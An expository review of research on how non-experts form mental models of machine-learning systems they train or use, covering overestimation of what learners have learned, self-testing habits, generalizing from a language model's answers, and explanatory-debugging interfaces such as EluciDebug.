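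### Expecting one correction to have a large effect

People often judge whether a system has learned something by whether its behavior changes immediately. Sandy, an 11-year-old, accidentally included some wrong images when training a classifier in Teachable Machine. When an adult asked whether they had made a difference, she moved around in front of the camera, saw the confidence score behave much as before, and said, "I don't think it did anything." Teachable Machine compares each new image with the stored examples to find the closest category, so a few wrong examples would matter mainly for new images that resembled them. Sandy may not have shown it any.

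One of the office workers made the same inference. She held a conversation in her manager's office, saw that the colour on the screen did not change and concluded that the system did not use sound. But sound was important for all four managers. The system combined it with other signals, so one conversation would not necessarily change the colour.

The effect of a correction also depends on when the person gives it. In *How do People Train a Machine?*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021) asked 12 novices to think aloud while teaching a neural network to recognise sketches, which it learned to do as they went along. The participants used very different strategies, and the order in which they presented the sketches mattered, particularly at the beginning. This is probably because the fifth sketch makes up a fifth of what the network has seen, while the hundredth makes up one per cent. Someone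 who gets used to large changes in the first few minutes could then think that the network has stopped learning from them. Participants understood the network better when they made simple changes to a drawing and watched the result, but some properties of neural networks still confused them.

Owners of the Nest thermostat had little idea how much each action affected what it learned. One wondered how much input it needed, and whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it. The Nest could also switch to an energy-saving mode when it detected no movement for about two hours. A man whose Nest had done this while he was at home turned the feature off, then walked past the device once an hour for six hours so that it would detect him. Another owner was worried because he thought he had taught his Nest never to use the energy-saving mode by often pressing a button to tell it he was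 still at home. The manufacturer did not publish the algorithm's details, so neither man could check.

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that people writing prompts generalised from single successes or failures. They took an instruction to be reliable if it worked once, and assumed the model could not do what they wanted if it failed once. But a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, and a small change in the conversation can also change its reply. Suppose an instruction works 70% of the time. Someone who tries it only once will probably see it succeed and not learn that it fails 30% of the time. If that one trial fails, they may discard a useful instruction. Three independent trials would all succeed only about a third of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$), so trying the instruction three times would usually show that it is unreliable.

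According to Yang and colleagues, when a model stopped improving, most non-experts who had built their own knew only to add more data. If that did not help, some switched to a more complicated type of model. None of the people they interviewed or surveyed had ever removed a feature to see what happened. The consultants started with a simple model and changed one part at a time, "so when it breaks you know why".

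The evidence for this last kind of error is less direct than for the others, because none of these studies asked people to predict how much one correction would change the system. The studies show that people drew conclusions too quickly, but not exactly how large a change they had expected.

### What changes with experience

Tullio and colleagues interviewed the same people over several weeks, so their study gives the best evidence on which mistakes fade. Participants' beliefs about the system's inputs improved because they had dropped many of the wrong inputs by the end. They named about two correct inputs on average in both the first week and the last.

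Their beliefs about how the system combined the inputs hardly changed. Two people thought it followed a list of yes-or-no rules. Two others thought it identified the manager's current activity and looked up how important that activity was. Three thought it compared the manager's activity with an average from the past. The eighth believed throughout that the manager was setting the colour by hand with a kind of remote control. When the screen showed red although her manager was free, she assumed the manager had finished working and forgotten to press the key.

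Half of the participants had screens that also showed up to three of the inputs behind the current colour. This did not noticeably improve their understanding. When they learned about a new input from the screen, they had usually forgotten it by the next week, unless the input was sound. The participant who believed in the remote control was in this group, and thought the displayed inputs were the manager's justification for choosing that colour.

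Users can often easily test a mistaken belief about an input. If they think the system reads the calendar, they can check whether the colour changes when a meeting starts, and rule the calendar out if it doesn't. A belief about the whole mechanism is harder to disprove, because users can fit almost any observation by adding a small detail. One participant noticed that the colour sometimes jumped between states and added a "confused" state to the theory. Tullio and colleagues suggest that the screens gave information at too low a level, since they named inputs without showing how the inputs related to one another or to the training.

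The thermostat owners' experience fits this. They became better at managing the Nest by making fewer changes and checking its schedule. The man who thought he had taught it not to save energy decided months later that it was instead hanging in a bad place to detect movement, which corrected his understanding of an input. Owners still found it hard to understand how the Nest learned. After nine months, one owner found that his Nest had stopped updating the schedule once he deleted some unwanted entries. He didn't know why and thought it was probably his fault.

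A short second attempt changed even less. Hong and colleagues offered their participants a bonus if they could train a better recogniser the second time. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.746 to 0.749. Four of the 22 people who said they would add more variety did not. The only significant change across the group was that fewer people varied the background, even though the recognisers were supposed to work anywhere. Participants had often tested their recognisers on photos much like their training photos, so many had seen little reason to change.

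These results come from people who were left largely to themselves, so they do not show that the deeper errors are permanent. The office system had also stopped learning before the screens went up, which meant participants could not watch it change in response to new examples. Some avoided discussing it with colleagues because they thought that would be cheating.

### How wrong the pictures are

Some non-experts had partly correct ideas about how the system worked, though nobody had taught them these ideas. The three office workers who thought in terms of averages understood the main idea, that the system compared current activity with past patterns. Another described something close to a decision tree, a standard method in which a program learns a series of branching questions.

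The volunteers who taught documents to an imaginary system also had useful intuitions. Some marked words with stars to show how strongly each should count, or called a piece of evidence weak or strong. Weights play roughly the same role in a linear classifier, a simple model that adds up weighted evidence to choose a label. Ramos and colleagues argue that a mental model needs only enough detail for the person's task. By that standard, one person Yang and colleagues interviewed did well. He built a system that recognised household noises, such as his microwave's ding, and it worked properly only in his own home, where he needed it.

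More recent work has found the same mix of correct and mistaken ideas. In *"What are they not telling me?" Learning machine learning*, Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025) gave 20 volunteers a tutorial of about two hours, had them build a model that classified gestures and then interviewed them. About half of the volunteers had doctorates, but none had used machine learning before. Some thought models were less biased than people, or that machine learning was best suited to hard problems, though it is often more useful for dull, repetitive ones. They also recognised that the choice of input features could introduce bias and that choosing an algorithm might require knowledge of the context.

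Except in Hong and colleagues' experiment and Yang and colleagues' survey, the groups who trained or lived with a system had only 8 to 23 people. Groups this small can show that a misconception exists, but not how common it is. Most people in Yang and colleagues' survey could program, and many were professional software engineers, so their mistakes may differ from those of people who have never written code.

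Some beliefs about AI systems that were errors in 2007 or 2020 are now reasonable because the technology has changed. Someone who assumes today that an AI system can read a cereal box is usually right, and a language model can follow a rule stated in plain English. Current models also follow instructions more reliably than those of 2023, so treating one as a colleague probably causes fewer problems than it did. But non-experts still judge from too few cases. In 2025, researchers reported that non-experts tend to edit a prompt until it works in one situation, without checking what the change does in others.

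Modern assistants also make it harder to have one correct picture, because users can give feedback that works in different ways seconds apart in the same window. If the assistant saves a user's sentence as a note, the user is right to expect it to change the next reply. A user should not expect the same from a thumbs-down that goes into a pool of ratings.

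## Overestimating what the system has learned

Someone can have the wrong picture of how a system works and still judge correctly how well it has learned. To check that judgment, researchers have to put the person's estimate and the system's performance on the same scale. The mental model discrepancy is the teacher's estimate of how well the system has learned minus its actual performance. If a teacher rates how well a robot has learned a sorting rule at 0.9 out of 1, and the robot gives the correct bin an average probability of 0.35, the discrepancy is +0.55. The discrepancy is positive when the teacher overestimates the system and negative when she underestimates it.

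*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used this measure to study people who taught a learner to tidy objects into bins. The researchers deliberately handicapped some of the learners, so they knew exactly what each one could learn.

### What the learner takes from one example

The teacher shows which bin an object belongs in, and the learner has to infer the rule. It scores each bin with a weighted sum of features, such as how near the bin is and whether its shape matches the object's, so different weights amount to different rules. It starts with a probability $b(\theta)$ for each candidate set of weights $\theta$ and updates them all after every example with Bayes' rule:

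$$b'(\theta) \propto p(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta), \qquad p(a \mid s, \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the object, $a$ is the bin the teacher chose, and $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is that bin's score under the weights $\theta$. In the learner's model, $\beta$ sets how reliably a teacher chooses the highest-scoring bin. The new probability of a rule is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the teacher's choice under that rule, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the rules add up to 1.

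The real learners had 1,024 candidate sets of weights, but this simplified example has only two candidate rules, "nearest bin" and "same shape". The learner assigns a 90% probability to a teacher choosing the bin her rule favours and 5% to each of the other two bins. The teacher follows the shape rule and picks objects for which the two rules favour different bins. Each example then multiplies the odds of the shape rule by 0.9/0.05, or 18. The table shows the probability that three different learners would assign to the shape rule.

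| Learner | Before teaching | After 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | 50% | 95% | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| Strong initial preference for the nearest bin | 1% | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| Cannot detect shape | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last learner never improves, because zero multiplied by 18 is still zero.

The teacher can't see these numbers. Every example ends with the object in the correct bin, regardless of what the learner has learned. She therefore can't tell a learner that has mastered the rule from one that needs two more examples or one that will never learn it.

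### Teachers who know the algorithm

Before recruiting participants, Huang and colleagues simulated teachers that knew the update rule perfectly but didn't know the learner's starting probabilities or which features it had. Each simulated task had 3 bins and 50 objects. One kind of teacher assumed that the learner started with no preference, applied the update rule to its own copy of the learner's beliefs, and chose whichever example would improve that copy most. When they had no information about the learner's actual state, the simulated teachers significantly overestimated what it had learned.

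The table shows how this can happen. A teacher who assumes she has the learner in the first row, when she actually has the one in the second, will believe after one example that it is 95% sure of the shape rule, when the true figure is 15%. After three more examples, her mistake hardly matters. If she actually has the learner in the third row, her estimate rises with every example while the learner's confidence stays the same, so the gap keeps growing. These simulated teachers overestimated the learner only because they assumed a more capable one, not because of wishful thinking or misconceptions about machine learning.

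Huang and colleagues then let the learner show which bin it predicted the teacher would choose each time she picked up an object. It moved faster when it was more confident. A more sophisticated simulated teacher, who kept a list of possible learners and crossed off those that didn't fit the guesses she saw, soon estimated the learner's performance almost perfectly. Her estimates were so accurate partly because her list always included the actual learner, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may be a strong assumption. A human teacher may never have considered that the learner might be unable to detect shape.

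### Eighty-seven human teachers

The human teachers were 87 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. On their screens, two rings of objects surrounded three numbered bins. An object in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and an object in the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Participants practised these rules and passed a quiz on them. They then had to teach the rules with as few examples as possible while making sure that the learner had understood.

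Each person taught one of three learners: one with no initial preference (a uniform prior), one that strongly preferred the nearest bin (a biased prior), or one that could not detect shape (a missing feature). They taught it twice, first without feedback and then with the learner moving towards its guess before each object went into its bin. After each round, they rated how strongly they agreed that the learner had correctly learned each rule. Huang and colleagues rescaled this rating to between 0 and 1 and subtracted the average probability that the learner gave to the correct bin.

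The learner that couldn't detect shape is the most informative case because it could never learn the outer-ring rule. When people couldn't see the learner's guesses, they overestimated how well it had learned the rule. Seeing the guesses sharply reduced this error. People also gave more examples, concentrating on the outer ring, until they realised that the learner wasn't going to learn the rule. The extra teaching made the learner slightly worse, perhaps because it could only account for the outer-ring examples by relying less on nearness. Even so, a more accurate estimate of what the learner has learned is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

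When the learner had a biased prior, seeing its guesses helped people teach it better. People saw it send outer-ring objects to the nearest bin, so they gave it more outer-ring examples, and it then sorted better than it had without feedback.

The uniform-prior learner could learn both rules and usually did. Feedback made no difference to its final performance, but it made teachers more confident that it had learned, and it brought their estimates closer to the truth. Both can be true only if they had been underestimating it before. (People can also underrate a system after correcting its errors, or see an improvement where there was none.)

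These results make sense if people were mostly guessing. In the round without feedback, all three learners looked identical on the screen, so people had no reason to rate the successful one above the one that couldn't learn the rule. A middling or cautiously favourable rating underrates a learner that has mastered the rule and greatly overrates one that can't represent it. The study is therefore better evidence that teachers can't tell these learners apart than that they are naturally optimistic.

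Its main weakness is that the round without feedback always came first. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had already seen the learner's guesses would have used what they knew about its behaviour in the round without feedback. But by the second round participants had also practised teaching and knew which questions would follow. Practice alone can't easily explain the results, though, because participants became more confident that the learner knew the shape rule when it could learn that rule, and less confident when it couldn't. The size of each discrepancy is less certain because it compares a level of agreement with a probability, and someone who strongly agrees that a learner knows a rule may not mean that the learner is right every time.

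Another group saw the learner's guesses at a constant speed, which gave no indication of its confidence. They taught just as effectively but tended to overestimate how well the learner had mastered the outer-ring rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the learner was confident in every guess.

### When the signal is a robot's gaze

In the follow-up, 17 students taught the same task to a PR2, a large two-armed research robot, which turned its head towards the bin it predicted they would choose. The robot had the biased prior, and nobody told the students what the head movements meant. Nine worked out that the robot was showing its idea of the rule. The other eight thought it was looking at the place the object had come from, or nodding to show that it had understood (turning to the bin directly in front of it looked much like a nod).

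The nine who read the gaze correctly gave more outer-ring examples, and their robot learned more. Their estimates of what the robot knew improved only for the inner-ring rule, which it had favoured from the beginning and which they now recognised it knew. The other eight showed none of these changes, but they still reported that the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. The groups are tiny, and Huang and colleagues describe the results as trends, but this one is worrying because it suggests that people can feel better informed by a signal they have misread. Hardly anyone noticed that the robot's head moved at different speeds.

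### What people learn from their own tests

Most systems don't show a guess before each example, but users can stop and test them. Whether testing helps depends on which cases users choose.

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, describe overestimation in terms of coverage, the share of a task's possible situations that the robot can handle after training. The situations might be all the positions in which a plant could stand on a tray. A teacher has overestimated how far the robot generalizes if she stops while there are still positions that it can't handle and that she hasn't demonstrated. If she demonstrates nearly the same thing twice, she has underestimated how much the first demonstration achieved. Sena and Howard score teaching by its efficiency, which is coverage divided by the number of demonstrations, so a teacher who reaches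 90% coverage with six demonstrations scores 15%.

In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a maze to teach it to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone. With no feedback, they gave too few demonstrations, and only seven taught it reasonably well. When they could see a map of the robot's predicted paths from 140 starting points, with successes in green and failures in red, everyone got close to full coverage. Median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next brought no significant further gain, which suggests that people mainly needed to see where the robot failed.

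A map like this is impractical when each test takes time. For the second experiment, Sena and Howard asked 36 workers at a plant nursery to teach a robot to lift plants out of a tray with 100 positions and drop them in a bin. The workers knew the job well but had no training in robotics. Each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds. There were four groups of nine, and each person taught the robot from scratch three times.

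| What the teacher saw during teaching | Average efficiency | Near-duplicate demonstrations | Positions left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Tests that the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Preset tests in the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

The counts in the last two columns are totals for each group. People who chose their own tests did little better than those who saw nothing. Watching the robot repeat the last demonstration helped people catch slips, such as demonstrating on the wrong plant, but it could not show what the robot would do elsewhere in the tray. The preset tests showed this, and the people who saw them almost stopped giving near-duplicate demonstrations.

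But the preset tests also left the most positions uncovered. The efficiency score rewards using few demonstrations, so a teacher can score well and still leave the robot unable to handle a large part of the tray. Running five tests after every demonstration took about two minutes, which left time for at most seven demonstrations in a 15-minute session. Some people may have run out of time, and others may have stopped because they thought the robot had seen enough, but Sena and Howard couldn't tell which. Averaged over the four groups, efficiency did not improve significantly with practice across the three sessions.

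The phone users whom Hong and colleagues asked to train an object recogniser also chose their own tests, and they made them easier than their training. Each of the 100 participants tested the recogniser with 15 photos, five of each object. Thirty of them didn't vary these photos at all. Others varied them less than they had varied their training photos:

| What participants varied | In training | In testing |
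|---|---|---|
| Distance or size | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Location | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |

A few people had trained the recogniser on opened packages or their contents, but nobody tested it on them. The test used fewer photos, which left less room for variety, and some people may just have wanted to finish a paid task. Still, most participants never checked whether the recogniser would work in a different place or light, even though the instructions had asked for one that worked anywhere.

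After the first test, 22 people said that they would change nothing or could not think of anything to change. One wrote, "Nothing it seems very robust after the learning phase". Their recognisers scored an average of 0.981 out of 1 on their own tests, which implies an average of about 0.68 for everyone else. Some of these recognisers may really have been better, since people chose their own objects and some sets were easier to tell apart. But scores also tended to be lower in tests against cluttered backgrounds, so someone who tested more strictly could get a worse result from an equally good recogniser. Hong and colleagues had no common set of test photos, so they could not measure how robust any of the recognisers was.

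If all 15 photos show a jar on the same kitchen counter, a perfect score is almost no evidence that the app will recognise the jar in a shop. The app also displayed only the name of the object it had recognised, without a confidence score, so users could not tell a narrow success from an easy one.

Most participants kept the same strategy on their second attempt. Even among those who wanted more varied training photos, only one mentioned varying the tests.

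### Generalizing from a few answers

Users of a language model often judge it without having trained it at all. They see it answer some questions and decide which others to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern in these judgements the human generalization function. It is written

$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

and stands for a person's belief that the model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly, after seeing its answer to another question $x'$. Subtracting what the person believed beforehand, $b(x \mid f)$, gives the change that the answer caused.

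This function describes beliefs that people form by watching a model rather than by training it. A teacher who trains a system knows which examples it received and may expect it to do well on those, while an observer sees only its answers. Both have to judge unseen cases from a few they have seen, so the observer's errors suggest mistakes a teacher might make when she tests her system, but they don't measure those mistakes.

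Vafa and colleagues showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to get it right. They then revealed the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles, and the survey did not name the model. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers did not change people's estimates. People learn little about a model's arithmetic, for example, from seeing it answer a question about a television comedy. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more and more of those pairs over seven rounds. They collected 18,972 judgements.

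BERT could predict these changes fairly well from the text of the questions, so people's generalizations follow a pattern. Wrong answers were more likely to change people's beliefs than right ones. BERT predicted a 46% chance that a person would change their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. People also seemed to treat some questions as easier than others. A right answer to a simple question about colours did little to raise their confidence in a model's chemistry, but a wrong answer lowered their expectations.

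Vafa and colleagues give an example of a better model producing worse results. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second does all the arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first may correctly conclude that it can only do arithmetic and use it for nothing else, so they get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second handle arithmetic and multivariable calculus may give it all their mathematics. If the three kinds of question come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

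In general, the performance that users get from a model is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of its use that goes to question $x$, and $t$ is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. An improvement to the model can raise $t$ on some questions and still lower the total, if it also leads people to bring it questions that it can't answer.

It is less clear whether this happened with real models. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models from 2023 or earlier by how well their answers matched the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. GPT-4 matched best, at 0.569, when mistakes and successes counted equally. When a mistake counted 99 times as much as a success, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, but the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored only 0.392. That gap is small, especially since it relies on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs. The ranking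 is also out of date, because current models answer nearly all such questions correctly.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume whatever is hard for a human is hard for a machine. They asked more than 900 people to predict how ChatGPT 3.5 would do on school mathematics problems. Participants expected it to do worse on problems that people found hard, but its success was not correlated with how many people got a problem wrong. Seeing it solve a hard problem raised their confidence more than seeing it solve an easy one, and seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their confidence more than seeing it fail a hard one.

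More experience did not fully correct this. In another of their experiments, people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw each result. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants gave every problem to the AI. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a "black box", without a name or human-like typing, 15% did. For a person testing a system they have trained, the same habit would mean trying a difficult case first and skipping the easy ones if the system succeeds.

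People may also be slow to revise their estimates. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant whose accuracy differed across grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. For example, suppose someone expects an assistant to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. After ten more answers, five of them wrong, she should expect 65%. If she adjusted her belief only half as much, she would expect about 72%.

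Expectations also carried over between tasks. When participants' estimate of the assistant's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate on the next task was three to four points higher, even though its accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. The assistant's accuracy stayed the same within each task, so the experiment did not test how people respond to an assistant that is learning from them. If people were as slow to update with a learning assistant, a teacher who expected a lot would keep overestimating a system that had stopped improving, and one who expected little would underestimate a system that had learned quickly.

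## Interfaces that show what was learned and take corrections

Users who see only what a system does have to infer what it learned by looking at a handful of cases. An interface can help by listing the reasons for each prediction, such as the words that sent a message to the spam folder, and letting users correct the reasons as well as the prediction. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) calls this approach explanatory debugging because the user fixes the cause of an error, as a programmer does with a faulty program.

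Their example is Alice, an engineer who wants email from her colleague Bob to go into different folders depending on its subject. If she moves Bob's message about hockey into her sports folder, the software might learn that messages about hockey belong there, or that messages from Bob do. If she can see the words and names that the software associates with the folder, she can remove "Bob" and keep "hockey". Otherwise, she would need many of Bob's messages to teach the difference by example, and collecting them might take until the end of the hockey season.

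### What people want to correct

The approach works only if users have reasons to give and the software can use them. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) tested this with pen and paper. They gave 13 students from outside computer science printed emails from the energy company Enron, which software had sorted into folders such as "Personal" and "Resume". Each printout included an explanation of the choice of folder, and the students could write anything on it to improve the sorting.

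The students made 331 suggestions. Just over half were to add or remove a word or some other feature, and 12% were to change how much a feature counted. Others went well beyond what the software could represent. One student wanted a reply to go wherever the original message had gone, and another wanted a message to count as company news because the chairman had sent it. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use about half of the suggestions if the software also had some general knowledge of English and of which words go with which topics. The students disagreed with the software 28% of the time, and the software was right in about a fifth of those cases.

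One student complained about an explanation of why two messages were similar. It highlighted a single shared word, "points", which the student thought was a terrible reason. But the software had used all the words in the messages, and the explanation showed only the shared words with the highest weights. The student mistook a fault in the explanation for a fault in what the software had learned.

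### Soundness and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from logic to describe how an explanation can go wrong. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system. The explanation that showed only "points" was incomplete. An explanation that presents a hundred weighted features as one simple rule is unsound, because the system doesn't follow that rule.

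An explanation that is both sound and complete may be too long to read. If a model uses 10,000 features, the designer can list them all, or list the ten most important and sacrifice completeness, or describe a simpler model that behaves similarly and sacrifice soundness. Extra detail can also confuse people. Stumpf and colleagues tested some explanations that listed words that counted against the chosen folder as well as words in favour of it. This made the explanations more complete, but none of the students said anything good about the negative words, and several didn't understand what they were for.

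To find out whether making an explanation less sound does more harm than making it less complete, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built a music recommender and explained it to 17 people with no background in computer science. For each person, the recommender found the 15 listeners with the most similar taste among 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and took artists from their playlists. A hundred decision trees then voted on which of those artists' songs to recommend, using features such as tempo and loudness. Participants listened to up to eight recommendations, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the recommender had chosen each song. The four versions of the explanations differed in how sound and how complete they were.

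Most of the people who received the middling version scored near the bottom for understanding, though the researchers had expected it to be the best compromise. Three of the four highest scores came from people who had received the most sound and most complete version. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. Participants understood better how the recommender chose artists when the explanations were more complete, but less well when they were more sound, perhaps because the detailed decision trees took up all their attention. People who got those trees without an overview of the whole process had some of the worst scores.

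Oversimplifying caused a different problem. One version explained each song as if it had been chosen for a single feature, much as a film service might say that it chose a film for its genre. Participants noticed, and one couldn't understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness and never mentioned energy. The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from this group. However, each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best.

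All 17 participants thought at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had a complete list of its inputs. One woman had read the list several times before she asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account. She then read it again and decided that it probably didn't. A complete list helps only if readers believe it is complete. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) treat such mistakes as a general problem, in which people infer things that an explanation never stated, and propose pairing explanations to guard against it.

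### How EluciDebug works

In their later study, Kulesza and colleagues avoided much of this tension by choosing a model simple enough to explain almost in full. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. It uses naive Bayes, a method that calculates how probable each folder is from the words in the message:

$$P(c \mid d) \propto P(c) \prod_n P(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

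Here $c$ is a folder and $d$ is the new message. $P(c)$ is the share of training messages in that folder, $P(w_n \mid c)$ is how common the word $w_n$ is in the folder, and $f_n$ is the number of times the word appears in the new message. The message goes to the folder with the higher result. The method is "naive" because it multiplies the probabilities as if each word occurred independently of the others.

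The program estimates how common a word is by counting:

$$P(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$F_{nc}$ is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the program uses. The smoothing term $p_{nc}$ adds imaginary occurrences, usually one per word. Without it, a word that had never appeared in the hockey folder would reduce the probability of hockey to zero, whatever else the message contained.

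EluciDebug lets the user change the smoothing term, $p_{nc}$. A panel shows two bars for every word the program uses, one for each folder, and a bar's height shows how common the word is in that folder. Dragging a bar up increases $p_{nc}$, as though the word had appeared more often in that folder. Suppose the program uses ten words, which appear 30 times in total in each folder, and "goalie" appears twice in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. The user drags the hockey bar for "goalie" up until its smoothing term rises from 1 to 6.

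| | "Goalie" in hockey | "Goalie" in baseball | Effect of one "goalie" on the odds of hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dragging | (1 + 2) / (10 + 30) = 0.075 | (1 + 0) / (10 + 30) = 0.025 | multiplies them by 3 |
| After dragging | (6 + 2) / (15 + 30) = 0.178 | 0.025 | multiplies them by about 7 |

Without a further adjustment, the edit would have less effect as the user labelled more messages. With ten times as many words in the hockey folder, "goalie" would have 20 real occurrences out of 300, and six imaginary ones would make little difference. The estimate would be (6 + 20) / (15 + 300), or 0.083, compared with 0.068 if she had never touched the bar. EluciDebug therefore increases the smoothing terms in proportion to the counts. The estimate is then (60 + 20) / (150 + 300), which is 0.178 again. Kulesza and colleagues made it a principle that the program should always honour feedback,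 because owners of learning thermostats had stopped giving feedback when the device appeared to ignore it.

For each message, the program also displays the words that influenced its decision, sized by importance and coloured by folder. Below them, a bar chart compares the number of messages in the two folders, which represents $P(c)$. After every edit, small arrows show which of the program's confidence levels went up or down, and a grey background marks any message that has changed folders. Users can undo as many edits as they like, since a well-meant edit can make the sorting worse. To keep the panel readable, the program starts with only the ten most informative words. In the researchers' tests, using up to 50 had not made it more accurate.

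### What the experiment found

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Each had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible, starting from five labelled messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, in which they could only label messages.

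The accuracy figures are F1 scores, which combine two measures: what fraction of the messages the program puts in a folder belong there, and what fraction of the messages that belong in the folder the program finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Average per person | Explanations and word editing | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words the program used during the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
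| F1 with all words from the labelled messages, calculated afterwards | 0.87 | 0.94 |

During the session, people who could edit words did better, with less feedback, than people who could only label. They added about 34 words, removed seven of the program's original ten and adjusted the importance of others 18 times. Each of their actions improved the F1 score about twice as much as a labeler's action did.

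But the people who could only label were at a disadvantage because their program used only ten words, however many messages they labelled. Text classifiers usually use most or all of the available words. When the researchers recalculated the scores that way, the result reversed, and the labelling group did better because it had labelled almost four times as many messages.

This recalculation used only the labels, not the word edits. With all the words included, the editing group's 47 labels alone gave an F1 score of 0.87, about the same as the 0.85 the group had reached with those labels and its edits. Editing may have helped partly by making up for the program's small vocabulary. Still, after any given number of actions, the labelling group never did better than the editing group, so editing has an advantage when examples or time are scarce. Editing may also discourage people from labelling.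 Three people in the editing group labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

After the session, everyone took a test of how well they understood the program. They read three short messages about swimming and tennis, and the researchers told them that the program had learned from these alone. They then had to say how it would classify 12 new messages and why, and the researchers scored only their reasons. The classification of each new message depended on either an obvious word (such as the name of the sport), a subtle word that happened to appear in the training messages, or the number of messages in each folder.

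| What decided the classification | Explanations and word editing (out of 8) | Labelling only (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Subtle words | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Number of messages in each folder | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The editing group scored 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the labelling group's 10.4. But during the test, only the editing group had a panel of important words like the one in EluciDebug. Most of the difference came from the subtle words, which the panel listed, so a person could earn these points by reading the panel without having learned much about the program during the previous half hour. The labelling group had the three training messages and could in principle have found the same words there, but they would have needed to realise first that a word like "Tuesday" might matter.

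The panel did not show how the number of messages in each folder mattered, and most people in each group got none of the questions about this right. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, even though the editing group had seen a bar chart of the folder sizes with every message they opened. People took in the list of words in the explanation but largely missed folder size, the other half of the formula.

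The test was also about an imaginary program trained on someone else's messages. It measured whether people knew how this kind of program learns, not whether they knew what their own program had learned about hockey.

### Giving names to a preference model's inferences

EluciDebug can show everything it learned because it learned very little. A panel of bars could not do this for a language model with billions of weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a large model to read the options, but describe each person's preferences with just ten named qualities. Their method, weights to words, finds these qualities automatically in five steps.

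It first samples pairs of options, such as two films, with some pairs alike and others very different. A language model then lists reasons why someone might prefer each option, groups the reasons into themes, and condenses these into ten qualities. Each quality has a name and a description of what it means to have a little or a lot of it. One quality for films was emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* as an example of the low end and *The Color Purple* as an example of the high end. The language model next compares pairs of options on each quality, which gives every option a score. Finally, for each quality, a regression finds the combination of the large model's 4,096 numbers that best predicts the scores. The system can then use those numbers to estimate, for example, the emotional depth of a film it has not scored.

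After each choice in the film and dilemma experiments, some participants saw three statements that the system had inferred from it, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version they could approve or remove each statement. In the other, they could move it along a scale of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system then looked for the ten weights $\theta$ that minimise

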